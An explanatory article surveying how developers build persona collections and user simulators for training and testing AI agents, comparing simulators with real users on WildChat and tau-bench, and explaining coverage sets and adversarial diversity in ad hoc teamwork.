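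The score is also easy to inflate. A cook who walks around the counter clockwise and one who walks anticlockwise may choose different actions at every step but still deliver the same onion at the same time. A cook who spins on the spot will differ from all the others almost everywhere. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that different actions can have identical results and suggest measuring differences in strategy instead. A later section explains subsequent work that selects partners using determinants or by the response they require.

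### How developers make large persona collections

Many developers of conversational agents now start from a ready-made collection of personas. Ge, Chan and colleagues at Tencent made one, Persona Hub, in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). They gave a language model texts from the web and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on giving injections to children, for example, produced a paediatric nurse. This method tends to miss people who are hardly visible on the web, such as children and beggars, so they also asked the model who had a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this for six rounds. In this step, the nurse led to a child with a chronic illness.

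After removing near-duplicates (personas with a similarity above 0.9 in wording or in meaning), Ge and colleagues had 1,015,863,523 personas, mostly one or two sentences long. They point out that this equals about 13% of the world's population, but that is weak evidence of coverage, because the number of nurses in the collection depends on what people write on the web, not on how many nurses there are. Removing near-duplicates in effect sets a lower limit on the minimum pairwise distance, but most of a population can still crowd into one region with similarities just below the threshold.

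The chip company NVIDIA starts from population statistics instead. Its *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) began with 100,000 records of fictional Americans and has since grown to about 53 million personas from seven countries. Meyer and Corneil describe the method in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*. For each persona, a program draws scores for the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and each is matched to a sentence such as "Generally reserved". A statistical model built from census and similar data then supplies realistic combinations of age, education, occupation and place of residence. Finally, a language model writes the persona's background, skills and hobbies, and turns everything into short descriptions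 of the persona in roles such as patient or traveller.

Such personas are used as training populations. NVIDIA trains its own models on conversations in which one language model plays a user based on a Nemotron persona and another plays the agent. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses 1,000 adult personas from the same collection to generate training data for an assistant.

Census tables can fix the proportions of ages and occupations, but they don't describe complete individuals. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes real datasets as too fragmented to reconstruct complete individuals, which leaves a language model to supply the rest. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) found contradictions in 63% of the life stories that a language model had written without any real material. One narrator remembered *The Lion King* and *Mary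 Poppins* as films from around the same time. Contradictions appeared in 18% of stories based on a real person's social media posts and 4% of short descriptions that people had written. Such contradictions would not lower any of the diversity scores above, and a few might raise a score by making a persona unusual.

### Why prompted personas resemble one another

The easiest way to create a training population is to ask a language model for a list of diverse people. Paglieri and colleagues found that this usually produces personas clustered around a few stereotypes, with hardly any extreme or unusual combinations of traits. Meyer and Corneil describe the same problem with customer queries, where asking for 10,000 produces variations on "the same handful of latent personas".

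A language model generates likely text, and the most likely person in any setting is close to a stereotype. Training on human preferences probably makes this worse. Raters reward polite and helpful answers, and a model trained on those ratings tends to play polite and helpful people. Paglieri and colleagues name this training as a partial cause, though they did not test it separately.

The sameness shows in how such personas behave. Paglieri and colleagues put personas generated by several standard methods in a car crash scenario and had them talk to the other driver. The personas stayed polite and cooperative even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. When asked for a joke, many told one about skeletons, atoms or a snail in a car dealership.

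### Evolving a program that writes personas

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to fix this by optimizing diversity directly. They optimized the program that writes the personas, rather than a list of personas, so that it would work for any setting a developer describes. They call this program a Persona Generator.

They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 50 questionnaires, using four established psychological ones as examples. Each has a setting, axes (usually two or three), and statements to rate on a five-point agreement scale. One is about how people in 2035 feel about AI taking over office work, with one axis for threat and one for opportunity. Another is about elderly villagers in rural Japan in 2010. They used 30 questionnaires for training, 10 for validation and 10 for the final test.

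The generator first assigns all the personas rough positions on the axes, taking the whole population into account, and then expands each one separately into a full description. The smaller language model Gemma 3 27B writes the text and also answers the questionnaire as each persona, responding to each statement without access to the previous ones. Averaging a persona's answers on each axis gives its position as a point, as in the shop example.

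Six scores then measure the spread of 25 such points. Four are the average distance, minimum distance, hull volume and dispersion. The fifth is the KL divergence from an ideal, evenly spread population. The sixth, which Paglieri and colleagues call coverage, is the share of 10,000 random points in the answer space that have a persona within a set radius. The radius is chosen so that an evenly spread population of the same size would reach at least 99% of the points. Unlike support coverage, this score is computed over possible answers and involves no real people. Paglieri and colleagues use all six scores together because each can be gamed alone. For example, a few outliers can inflate the hull volume, and a population with large gaps can still have a high average distance.

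They used AlphaEvolve to improve the generator. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best-scoring versions. The search ran for 500 rounds over about three days and made about 25 million calls to Gemma. The successful programs chose positions on the axes with a sampling scheme that spreads points evenly, wrote personas in the first person, and replaced childhood memories with beliefs and rules for everyday decisions.

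On the ten test questionnaires, the best evolved generator covered 82% of the answer space, compared with 44% for personas with only a name. The best of the four competing methods covered 73%. Another competitor, Diversity Prompting, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in one pass from the same starting code and goal, covered 65%. The evolved generator led on every test score with populations of 25 personas, and on all but KL divergence with populations of 100. These results come from a single run of the search, so it is unclear how much another run would differ.

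### Comparison with 1,000 real personality tests

An evenly spread population could still be nothing like real people. Paglieri and colleagues therefore compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real responses to the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. They measured the share of real responses that had a persona close by, using a nearest-neighbour rule like the one in the previous section. The table shows this share, coverage of the answer space on the ten test questionnaires (also with 100 personas), and the results of two product tests discussed below. "Concordia" is the persona generator included in the simulation library of that name. It invents formative memories for each persona.

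| | Answer space covered | Real people covered | KL divergence from real people | Meal-plan problems found | Relocation problems found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona Generator | 59% | 62.9% | 0.99 | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Diversity Prompting | 52% | 54.1% | 2.16 | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron Personas | 31% | 51.5% | 3.00 | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Concordia | 42% | 44.0% | 3.73 | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Names only | 23% | 28.1% | 5.03 | 15.7% | 46.9% |

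The 62.9% figure should be compared with the human-to-human baseline. When other real people replaced the personas, they covered 91.1%. In repeated samples of 80 personas, the evolved generator reached 67.8% of that 91.1%, so it still missed about a third of what a real sample would have covered.

Ninety-eight percent of the evolved personas lay within the range of real responses, so the extra diversity did not come from absurd personalities. All the other methods scored 100%, including the names-only personas, which stayed within the range because they were ordinary.

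The comparison with Nemotron is uneven because the evolved generator receives the axes as an input and can deliberately place personas along them, while the Nemotron personas were drawn at random from a general-purpose collection. The real responses also came from people who chose to take personality tests on a website, whereas Nemotron aims to match the US population. Diversity Prompting is a fairer competitor because its program had the same information as the evolved generator. In the repeated samples, the evolved generator led Diversity Prompting by 7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.

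Nemotron's personality scores have a realistic spread by design, yet its personas covered little more than half of the real responses. Much of the variation presumably disappears when one language model turns the scores into a life story, or when another acts it out. Matching demographics doesn't prevent this either. Rahimzadeh and colleagues selected personas to match the demographic mix of the respondents to two American opinion surveys. The distance between the personas' answers and the real ones was still 0.35 for one survey and 0.38 for the other, against human baselines of 0.06 and 0.08.

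For personality tests, pursuing diversity brought the personas closer to people. Some of the six scores reward an even spread of answers, and the average distance rewards extreme answers. Real answers follow neither pattern, so at some point further optimization would presumably make the personas match people less well.

There is also reason to doubt that questionnaire diversity predicts much about behavior outside questionnaires, because the personas printed in the paper contain their own scores. Elias, an electrician who has lost work to automation, says "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and AGI Threat Appraisal is one of the axes the questionnaire measures. A language model playing Elias hardly needs to infer how an electrician would feel, because the answer is in its prompt. A spread of answers obtained this way shows that the model follows instructions, but it is weaker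 evidence that Elias would complain, hesitate or change his mind like a real person in a conversation about something else.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

Two product tests come closer to what a developer needs. In each, 25 personas from every method reacted to a flawed plan from an invented product. One product was a food app that charged $140 for a week of meals and delivered them only at fixed times. The other was an AI assistant that planned a move to London. A language model extracted the problems the personas raised, and Paglieri and colleagues pooled them across all methods into one list. The last two columns of the table show the share of this list each method found, averaged over ten repetitions.

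The evolved personas noticed that people in shared flats may not have enough fridge space and that some older customers need to order by landline. On the meal plan, their lead over Diversity Prompting was within the margin of error. Names alone found only 15.7% of the problems, but the judge rated those reactions the most plausible, at 4.96 out of 5. A developer who checked only whether simulated customers sounded realistic would have picked the population that found the fewest problems. The percentages count only problems raised by at least one of the five methods, with no data from real customers, so even a score of 100% could leave many problems undiscovered.

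The car crash and the jokes give some evidence that the variety carries over to free conversation. Some evolved personas argued until one demanded the police, while others calmly exchanged insurance details and offered each other biscuits. Their jokes ranged from dry to dark. A numerical comparison of the texts also favoured the evolved generator, but Paglieri and colleagues call such comparisons noisy because they don't separate differences in style from differences in meaning. The researchers had no recordings of real drivers or real people's jokes for comparison.

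*MatrAIx* (2026), which contains 8.3 billion persona records, tested whether agents act on their descriptions in surveys, chats, websites and apps. In 400 controlled trials, the agents correctly showed or withheld the assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. Language models can evidently follow a description that specifies a behaviour, but most personas in large collections specify an occupation, a family and some hobbies, and leave the behaviour to the model.

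This may explain why Triaridis and colleagues' simulated coding users covered less of the range of real behaviour when given ready-made personas, and more when given descriptions of behaviour. It is hard to predict how somebody will ask for help with a program from knowing that they are a nurse who likes hiking.

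## Comparing simulated users with real conversations

A developer who has records of real conversations can compare simulated users with the people in them. Mehri and colleagues (2026) compared 24 user simulators with logs of people asking a chatbot for help with code or writing. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with people they paid to play customers. Both teams found that simulated users differ greatly from people, but they disagree about which simulators come closest.

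### From conversations to frequencies

Mehri and colleagues took their real conversations from WildChat, a dataset of conversations between people and a public chatbot on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They drew 5,000 unique English conversations in which the user wanted working code and 5,000 in which the user wanted a piece of writing.

A language model writes a short summary of the user's goal in each real conversation. The simulator receives this summary and pursues the goal in a new conversation with an assistant. Its instructions mention that people make typos, find typing tedious and spread information over several messages. When it has reached the goal, it sends a fixed signal to end the conversation. Each simulator produces 5,000 conversations per task with the same goals as the real ones, so differences in behaviour are unlikely to come from differences in goals.

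A language model then describes each user's behaviour under six headings. Four cover the whole conversation: how the user makes requests, how they respond to the assistant's answers, what background they give, and their style. The other two label the function of each message, such as asking for information, rejecting a suggestion or saying thank you, using two established schemes. The model has to leave out the subject of the conversation, so it calls a Python script "the target artifact". Otherwise, two people asking about Python might look alike even if they behaved differently.

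An embedding model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the real and simulated descriptions together into 500 groups. It starts with 500 centres, assigns every description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps. If a group contains 30 real users and 2 simulated ones, its share is 0.6% of the real users and 0.04% of the simulated ones. The divergences defined earlier then compare the two sets of shares.

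Mehri and colleagues tested whether the groups made sense to people by showing 15 graduate students sets of three descriptions, two of them from the same group. The students picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Changing the number of groups from 50 to 2,000 hardly affected the ranking of the simulators. The choice of embedding model mattered somewhat more, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.97.

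### The size of the gap

Mehri and colleagues built a human-to-human baseline by matching every real conversation with another from WildChat that had a similar goal but a different user. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of people, which can be at most 0.69, was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, HumanLM-opinion and GPT-5.4, all scored about 0.25, nearly nine times the baseline. The closest on writing was UserLM-8b, which scored 0.41, about twenty times the baseline. Its developers trained this small model to write the user's side of WildChat conversations. Mehri and colleagues advise caution about its results because its training data overlaps with the test data.

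Larger models were not reliably closer to people. On coding, where a lower score means closer to people, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.423 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 0.469. Training a language model to be a helpful assistant may also make it less like people. On writing, a small Qwen model scored 0.557 before this training and 0.609 after it, though Mehri and colleagues tested only that one pair.

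Simulated users make roughly the same requests as real users but communicate differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence on coding was 0.126 for requests alone but 0.550 for communication style. Scores for single headings are hard to interpret without their own baselines. For one of the two schemes that label messages, two sets of real coding users were 0.321 apart, presumably because a short list of standard labels gives many conversations nearly the same description, and the algorithm then splits them almost arbitrarily. UserLM-8b's 0.505 under this heading is therefore much less alarming against a baseline of 0.321 than against one of 0.028.

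Mehri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell real users from simulated ones using the 1,024 numbers. Its accuracy ranged from 90.9% for UserLM-8b on coding to 99.6% for a small Qwen model on writing, and was 94.7% for GPT-5.4 on coding. With equal numbers of real and simulated users, no classifier can be more accurate than (1 + total variation distance)/2, so the distance for GPT-5.4 on coding is at least about 0.89. But a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.248 means that a classifier given only each user's group, out of the 500, could be at most about 84% accurate. Sorting users into groups therefore discards much of the difference between real and simulated users. Some of what it discards may be unimportant, since a classifier will use any consistent difference, however trivial.

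### Missed and invented behaviours

The groups also show what the simulators get wrong. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, Mehri and colleagues compared the words used to describe groups that were mostly real, mostly simulated or balanced. The simulator reproduced users who ask for alternatives, reject a proposed solution or point out errors. It missed users who write tersely, give orders and treat the assistant purely as a tool. It also invented enthusiastic, grateful users who greet the assistant and say goodbye.

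Several of the terms for invented behaviour, such as "direct termination", concern how the conversation ends. They may reflect the fixed signal that simulators have to send when they finish. If so, the experiment created part of the gap, because real users leave without sending a signal.

Comparing the full text of conversations misses most of the gap between simulated and real users on coding, and can also mislead a developer about which simulator to choose. On coding, this comparison ranked UserLM-8b last of 24 simulators, with a divergence of 0.170, although it was one of only two that had learned from real people. On writing, the comparison missed less of the gap, with divergences between 0.28 and 0.43.

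### Mixing simulators

If half of a shop's customers are type 1 and half are type 2, a simulator that plays only one type is badly wrong, but an equal mixture of a type 1 simulator and a type 2 simulator is exactly right. Mehri and colleagues tried mixing pairs of simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation.

On a fixed set of groups, the Jensen–Shannon divergence of an equal mixture cannot exceed the average of its two members' divergences, so a mixture is only interesting if it scores lower than its better member. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together scored 0.226 on coding, against 0.246 for Gemini alone. The largest improvement on coding came from adding UserLM-8b to the open model gpt-oss-120b, which lowered the score from 0.343 to 0.309. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, which behaves similarly, raised the score from 0.297 to 0.346.

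Adding a second simulator helps only if it supplies behaviour that real users show and the first one lacks. GPT-5.4 mini differed from the other simulators more than any except UserLM-8b, but adding it to GPT-5.4 worsened the coding score from 0.248 to 0.291. Similarity between simulators also limits what mixing can achieve, and in 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. *Wrong Together* (2026), which studies simulated survey answers across countries, warns that models may agree because they share an error. No mixture can supply a kind of user that none of its simulators produces, and the best pair on coding was still eight times as far from real users as the baseline.

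### Paid customers on τ-bench

τ-bench, the benchmark with the simulated customer Mei Davis, has 165 shop and airline tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues ran all of them with people as the customers. They recruited 451 participants in the United States, gave them the instructions a simulator would receive, and collected three conversations for each task. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Afterwards, participants filled in a survey about how well it had done. The 31 simulators carried out the same tasks with the same agent, and language models filled in the same survey.

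The User-Sim Index summarizes the comparison as the average of six scores out of 100. Four of them describe the customer's messages: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how they express doubt or ask questions, and how they react when something goes wrong. Each combines several features, which a program counts by matching words and patterns. If a feature has an average of M among simulated customers and H among people, its score is

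feature score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's messages, which gives a score of 7.

The fifth score is 100 × (1 − outcome calibration error). This error measures whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated customers as with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, using the agent's average success across all the simulators. With s₁ for the agent's success rate with the simulator in group 1, h₁ for its success rate with people, n₁ for the number of tasks in the group and N for the total,

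outcome calibration error = (n₁/N)|s₁ − h₁| + … + (n₅/N)|s₅ − h₅|

Suppose an agent is tested on 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. On the easy tasks, it succeeds with 90% of simulated customers and 75% of people. On the hard tasks, it succeeds with 30% of simulated customers and 35% of people. The average error, weighted by the number of tasks, is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 points. The overall success rates, 66% and 59%, differ by only 7 points because the simulation overestimates success on easy tasks and underestimates it on hard ones, so the errors partly cancel.

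The sixth score measures how closely the simulated survey answers agree with the real ones. Language models tended to rate the experience more favorably than the participants did. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as far more human-like, though it rated task completion slightly lower.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. DeepSeek was close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6 against 93.5) but not in communication style (45.1 against 87.4). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same outcome calibration error as people, 0.081, but scored only 60.3 on the index. The agent can therefore succeed about as often with a simulator as with people even when the conversations are quite different.

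### Why agents do better with simulated customers

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer all the details, put up with mistakes and never become frustrated.

In one task, a customer had to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, mentioned that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to go ahead and add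 bags to a booking for a different trip.

Early disclosure may affect the success rate less than this explanation suggests. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench and changed only the simulated user. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. The simulators' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which their instructions forbade. Yet conversations with this fault succeeded about 4 percentage points less often on average. In those that did succeed, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it got the same score for doing less of the work that the task was meant to test.

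Success fell much further, by about 52 points, in the much rarer cases where simulated users stopped too early, accepted the wrong outcome or gave up on their goal. People may well do these things more often than simulators, which would explain some of the difference, but Jain and Sandhu did not test people.

The scoring rule may explain more of the apparent inflation. Since τ-bench accepts only one final database state, a conversation counts as a failure when the person settles for another reasonable solution. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures. They also considered a third of its successes to be failures or only partly successful. The 63.6% therefore doesn't reliably measure how often the agent served people well, and some of the inflation may come from simulators following the script more strictly than people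 do.

Success rates were lower with all four simulators trained specifically to behave like people than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to difficulty following complicated instructions, not to realism. A low success rate is therefore not evidence that a simulator is realistic.

### Two rankings that disagree

HumanLM-opinion was practically level with the best simulator in the coding comparison and came last of all 31 on the User-Sim Index. It isn't the only simulator whose position changed. Seven appear in both studies:

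| | Divergence on coding (lower is better) | Divergence on writing (lower is better) | User-Sim Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 | 61.7 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.533 | 62.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.343 | 0.537 | 67.8 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 | 62.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 | 64.6 |
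| Real people | 0.028 | 0.020 | 92.7 |

The order is nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between closeness on coding and the index, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This gives no support for treating the two as measures of the same thing. It doesn't show that they are opposed either, because there are only seven simulators and five of them are within three points of one another on the index.

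One likely reason is that the tasks differ. A WildChat simulator only needs to pursue a goal plausibly, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep to a list of names, order numbers and conditions. HumanLM-opinion did worst on giving information, scoring 19.5 out of 100, while no other simulator scored below 50. A small model that loses track of its role would produce this result, and the WildChat comparison would hardly reveal that problem.

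That explanation doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far more capable model. It scored low on expressing doubt (48.9) and reacting to errors (45.3), possibly because the formula compares ratios, which makes it very sensitive to rare behaviour. In a smaller test on 50 tasks, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8% of their messages. GPT-5 mini never did, which gives a score of 0. With different instructions, it did so in 1.0% of messages, which gives a score of 89. A change that small would barely show up in Mehri and colleagues' groups.

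The index also compares averages, so it mostly misses how much people differ from one another. If half of the real customers wrote 2 words per message and the other half wrote 20, a simulator that always wrote 11 would score 100 for message length. The 500 groups would separate the 2-word, 11-word and 20-word users. The index includes how much message length varies within a conversation, but not how much it varies between customers. Comparing averages can therefore give a uniform simulator too high a score, but it can't explain a low score like HumanLM-opinion's, because a simulator with the right mix of customers would also have the right averages.

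The WildChat comparison doesn't include the survey or the outcome calibration error, but these don't explain the difference in HumanLM-opinion's results either, because it averages only 35 on the four scores for behaviour alone. The most likely explanation is that it imitates people asking for code better than people following a script. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator that did well on one task will do well on another.

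### Correcting the averages

Attempts to correct simulators with better prompts show why averages are a poor target. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

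*AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated users of a search system, who wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Changing the prompt improved such figures, but a classifier could still easily tell real sessions from simulated ones with every prompt tried. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted faults in simulated users and found that making them stop too early could bring them closer to real users on one set of measures, because their conversations had been too long to begin with.

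### Limits of the reference samples

Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that people who tried a chatbot on Hugging Face probably include unusually many programmers. Their sample also provides no evidence about users who write in other languages, and it is old. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the assistants were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The simulated users talked to a Qwen model from 2026.

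This matters because people react to what the assistant does, and a better assistant leaves them less to correct. Both sets of people in the human-to-human baseline used the old assistants, so the baseline doesn't include the effect of changing the assistant, and even a perfect simulator might not reach 0.03. A fairer baseline would need new conversations between people and the Qwen assistant.

The τ-bench participants used the same agent as the simulators, which avoids that problem, but they were playing a part. Most were native speakers of English, and real customers differ in dialect and age in ways that affect results on τ-bench. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also kept only the conversations that a language model rated as good enough role-play. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. A filter like this may remove participants who are careless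 or inconsistent, as real customers can be.

Someone who is paid to book a flight also won't decide against booking it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Given the real conversation up to a certain point, a simulator wrote the customer's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for customers who later paid, and 0.40 higher for those who never did. Non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of their simulated ones.

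Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The overall error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator now made the buyers too reluctant. The population looked right on average, but the wrong people were losing interest. Neither the WildChat groups nor the User-Sim Index would detect this, because neither compares people by what they eventually did.

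### Assistants trained with closer simulators

These scores matter to a developer mainly if simulators that behave more like real users produce better assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators*, mentioned earlier, offers the most direct evidence. The study trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model trained further on real users' messages from WildChat. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time.

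The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the original assistant, so people saw no improvement. The one trained with the WildChat simulator won 58.1% (95% interval: 54.3% to 61.8%). Testing the first assistant with the role-playing model would not have revealed the problem, because its score there had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the WildChat simulator as the user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. Testing an assistant with a simulator it never trained with is therefore a useful check that takes little effort.

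The researchers also trained assistants with two intermediate simulators, but did not test these with live participants. They compared the assistants on WildBench, which takes tasks from real conversations and uses language models as judges. The assistant trained with the plain role-player beat the original in 55.4% of comparisons. This rose to 59.9% when each conversation began with a real user's first message, to 61.3% when the simulator also received descriptions such as "Be Impatient", and to 68.4% with the WildChat simulator. Using a larger role-playing model did not clearly improve the result, but using a larger WildChat simulator raised it to 75.0%.

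These results support building simulators from real behaviour, but they don't show that a lower divergence predicts a better assistant. The researchers didn't calculate their simulators' divergences, and WildBench comes from the same source as the best simulator. The advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in coding or mathematics. The researchers explain this by saying that coding and mathematics usually have a correct answer, so the user's manner matters less. The pattern also fits Mehri and colleagues' finding that UserLM-8b, which learned from WildChat in a similar way, was the closest simulator on writing but not on coding.

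Other work from 2026 has improved the simulators' scores without settling the question. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on 13 kinds of difficult behaviour and reports its largest gain on a version of the User-Sim Index. Early in training, one model announced the behaviour instead of showing it in 41% of its attempts, with phrases like "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) does train assistants with its simulators, but compares the assistants on WildBench, not with people.

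A large difference in style can also be harmless. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent that searches for objects and can ask its user for clarification succeeded in 29 of 50 tasks with a simulated user and 27 of 50 with a person. The simulated user's answers averaged 30.2 words and the person's 4.3. A few words were usually enough to identify the object, and the agent's extra failures with the person came mainly when a short answer fitted several objects in view. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference in success rate.

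## Counting partners by the response they require

Partners who behave differently may still require the same response, as the shop's type 1 and type 4 customers do when the agent reads both languages. Developers can therefore measure response coverage by identifying the response each partner requires and counting the different responses.

Suppose an agent can learn three replies, A, B and C, and will meet five partners. The table shows the reward each reply earns.

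| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Partner 2 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Partner 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Partner 4 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Partner 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner. Here, policy A is the best response to partners 1, 2 and 3, B to partner 4, and C to partner 5. An agent that trains with only the first three partners learns only A, however differently those partners behave, and earns an average reward of 5.6 across all five. An agent that uses the best response to each partner averages 8.6. Training with partners 1, 4 and 5 would be enough for an agent to learn all three policies.

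To reach 8.6, the agent has to recognize which partner it is playing with. If it can't, training with partners 1, 4 and 5 makes things worse, because the best single reply to those three is B, which averages only 3.8 over all five. Recognition can be easy in a repeated game. An agent that tries A once earns at least 8 with the first three partners, 1 with partner 4 and 0 with partner 5, so it can choose the best reply from the second round on and average 8.3 over ten rounds. An agent trained only with the first three partners never had a reason to try anything but A.

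### Why different actions are not enough

Two well-known methods encourage partners to act differently from one another. Trajectory diversity (TrajeDi), from 2021, adds the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the partners' trajectories, the full records of their games, to the training objective. Maximum entropy population-based training adds a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy. If one cook always fetches an onion in some situation and another always fetches a dish, the average policy chooses each half the time and has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. If both always fetch onions, the entropy is 0. But the average policy of two identical cooks who each choose between the onion and the dish at random, with equal probability, also has an entropy of 0.69.

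Neither method checks whether a new partner needs a new response, and the partners may not even act very differently. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that maximum-entropy populations learned similar behaviour despite being trained with different random seeds, settings and network designs.

Partners can also act almost alike and still need different responses. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) uses a signalling game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. The other player then guesses the number or declines to guess. The reward is 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong guess and 0 for declining. Suppose two senders use the same code, except that one swaps the signals for 2 and 3. They act identically half the time, but a guesser who has learned the first sender's code averages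 0 with the second, no better than declining every time. There are 24 codes that give each number its own signal, and each needs its own decoding.

### The minimum coverage set

Rahman, Cui and Stone (2023) formalized this idea in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*. They define a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every partner policy possible in the environment. A coverage set remains one when policies are added, so the set of all policies is trivially a coverage set. A minimum coverage set is a coverage set that stops being one if any member is removed. For the five partners, the minimum coverage set is {A, B, C}.

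Despite the name, it need not be the smallest coverage set. If A and B suit one partner equally well, and A and C suit another equally well, then {A} and {B, C} both meet the definition.

Rahman and colleagues propose that a training population should contain, for each policy in the minimum coverage set, at least one partner to whom that policy is the best response. This is the exact version of response coverage, except that it is defined over every possible partner instead of the people who will use the agent.

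The definition ignores how much each response is worth. In the example, an agent that has learned A and B but not C still averages 8.2, because B earns a reward of 4 with partner 5. An agent that has learned A and C but not B averages 7.2. Each agent lacks one of the three responses, but the second loses more than three times as much reward. A developer who counts responses should therefore also report the reward lost when each one is missing.

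### Rewarding incompatibility

If the right response to one partner fails with another, the second partner requires a different response. Two methods from 2023, BRDiv and LIPO, use this fact to search for partners, an approach called adversarial diversity. They train several partners, each with its own matching response. The objective rises with the reward each partner earns with its own response and falls with the reward it earns with responses meant for other partners.

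Rahman and colleagues show that this can go wrong in a very simple game. Two players walk to the corners of a grid, and their shared reward depends on which corners they reach:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom right | Bottom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Top right | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Bottom right | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The best response is always to join the partner, so the minimum coverage set has four members. LIPO's objective is the total reward of the matching pairs minus α times the total reward of the mismatched ones, where the developer chooses α. Four partners who head for four different corners score 36 − 48α. Two partners who head for the top left and two who head for the top right score 40 − 40α, which is higher for every positive α. This second set also scores higher on BRDiv's objective. So neither method can find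 all four corners by optimizing its objective, whatever the value of α.

The loss in this game is modest. An agent that has learned only the two top corners, and can identify its partner, averages 8 instead of 9 across the four kinds of partner.

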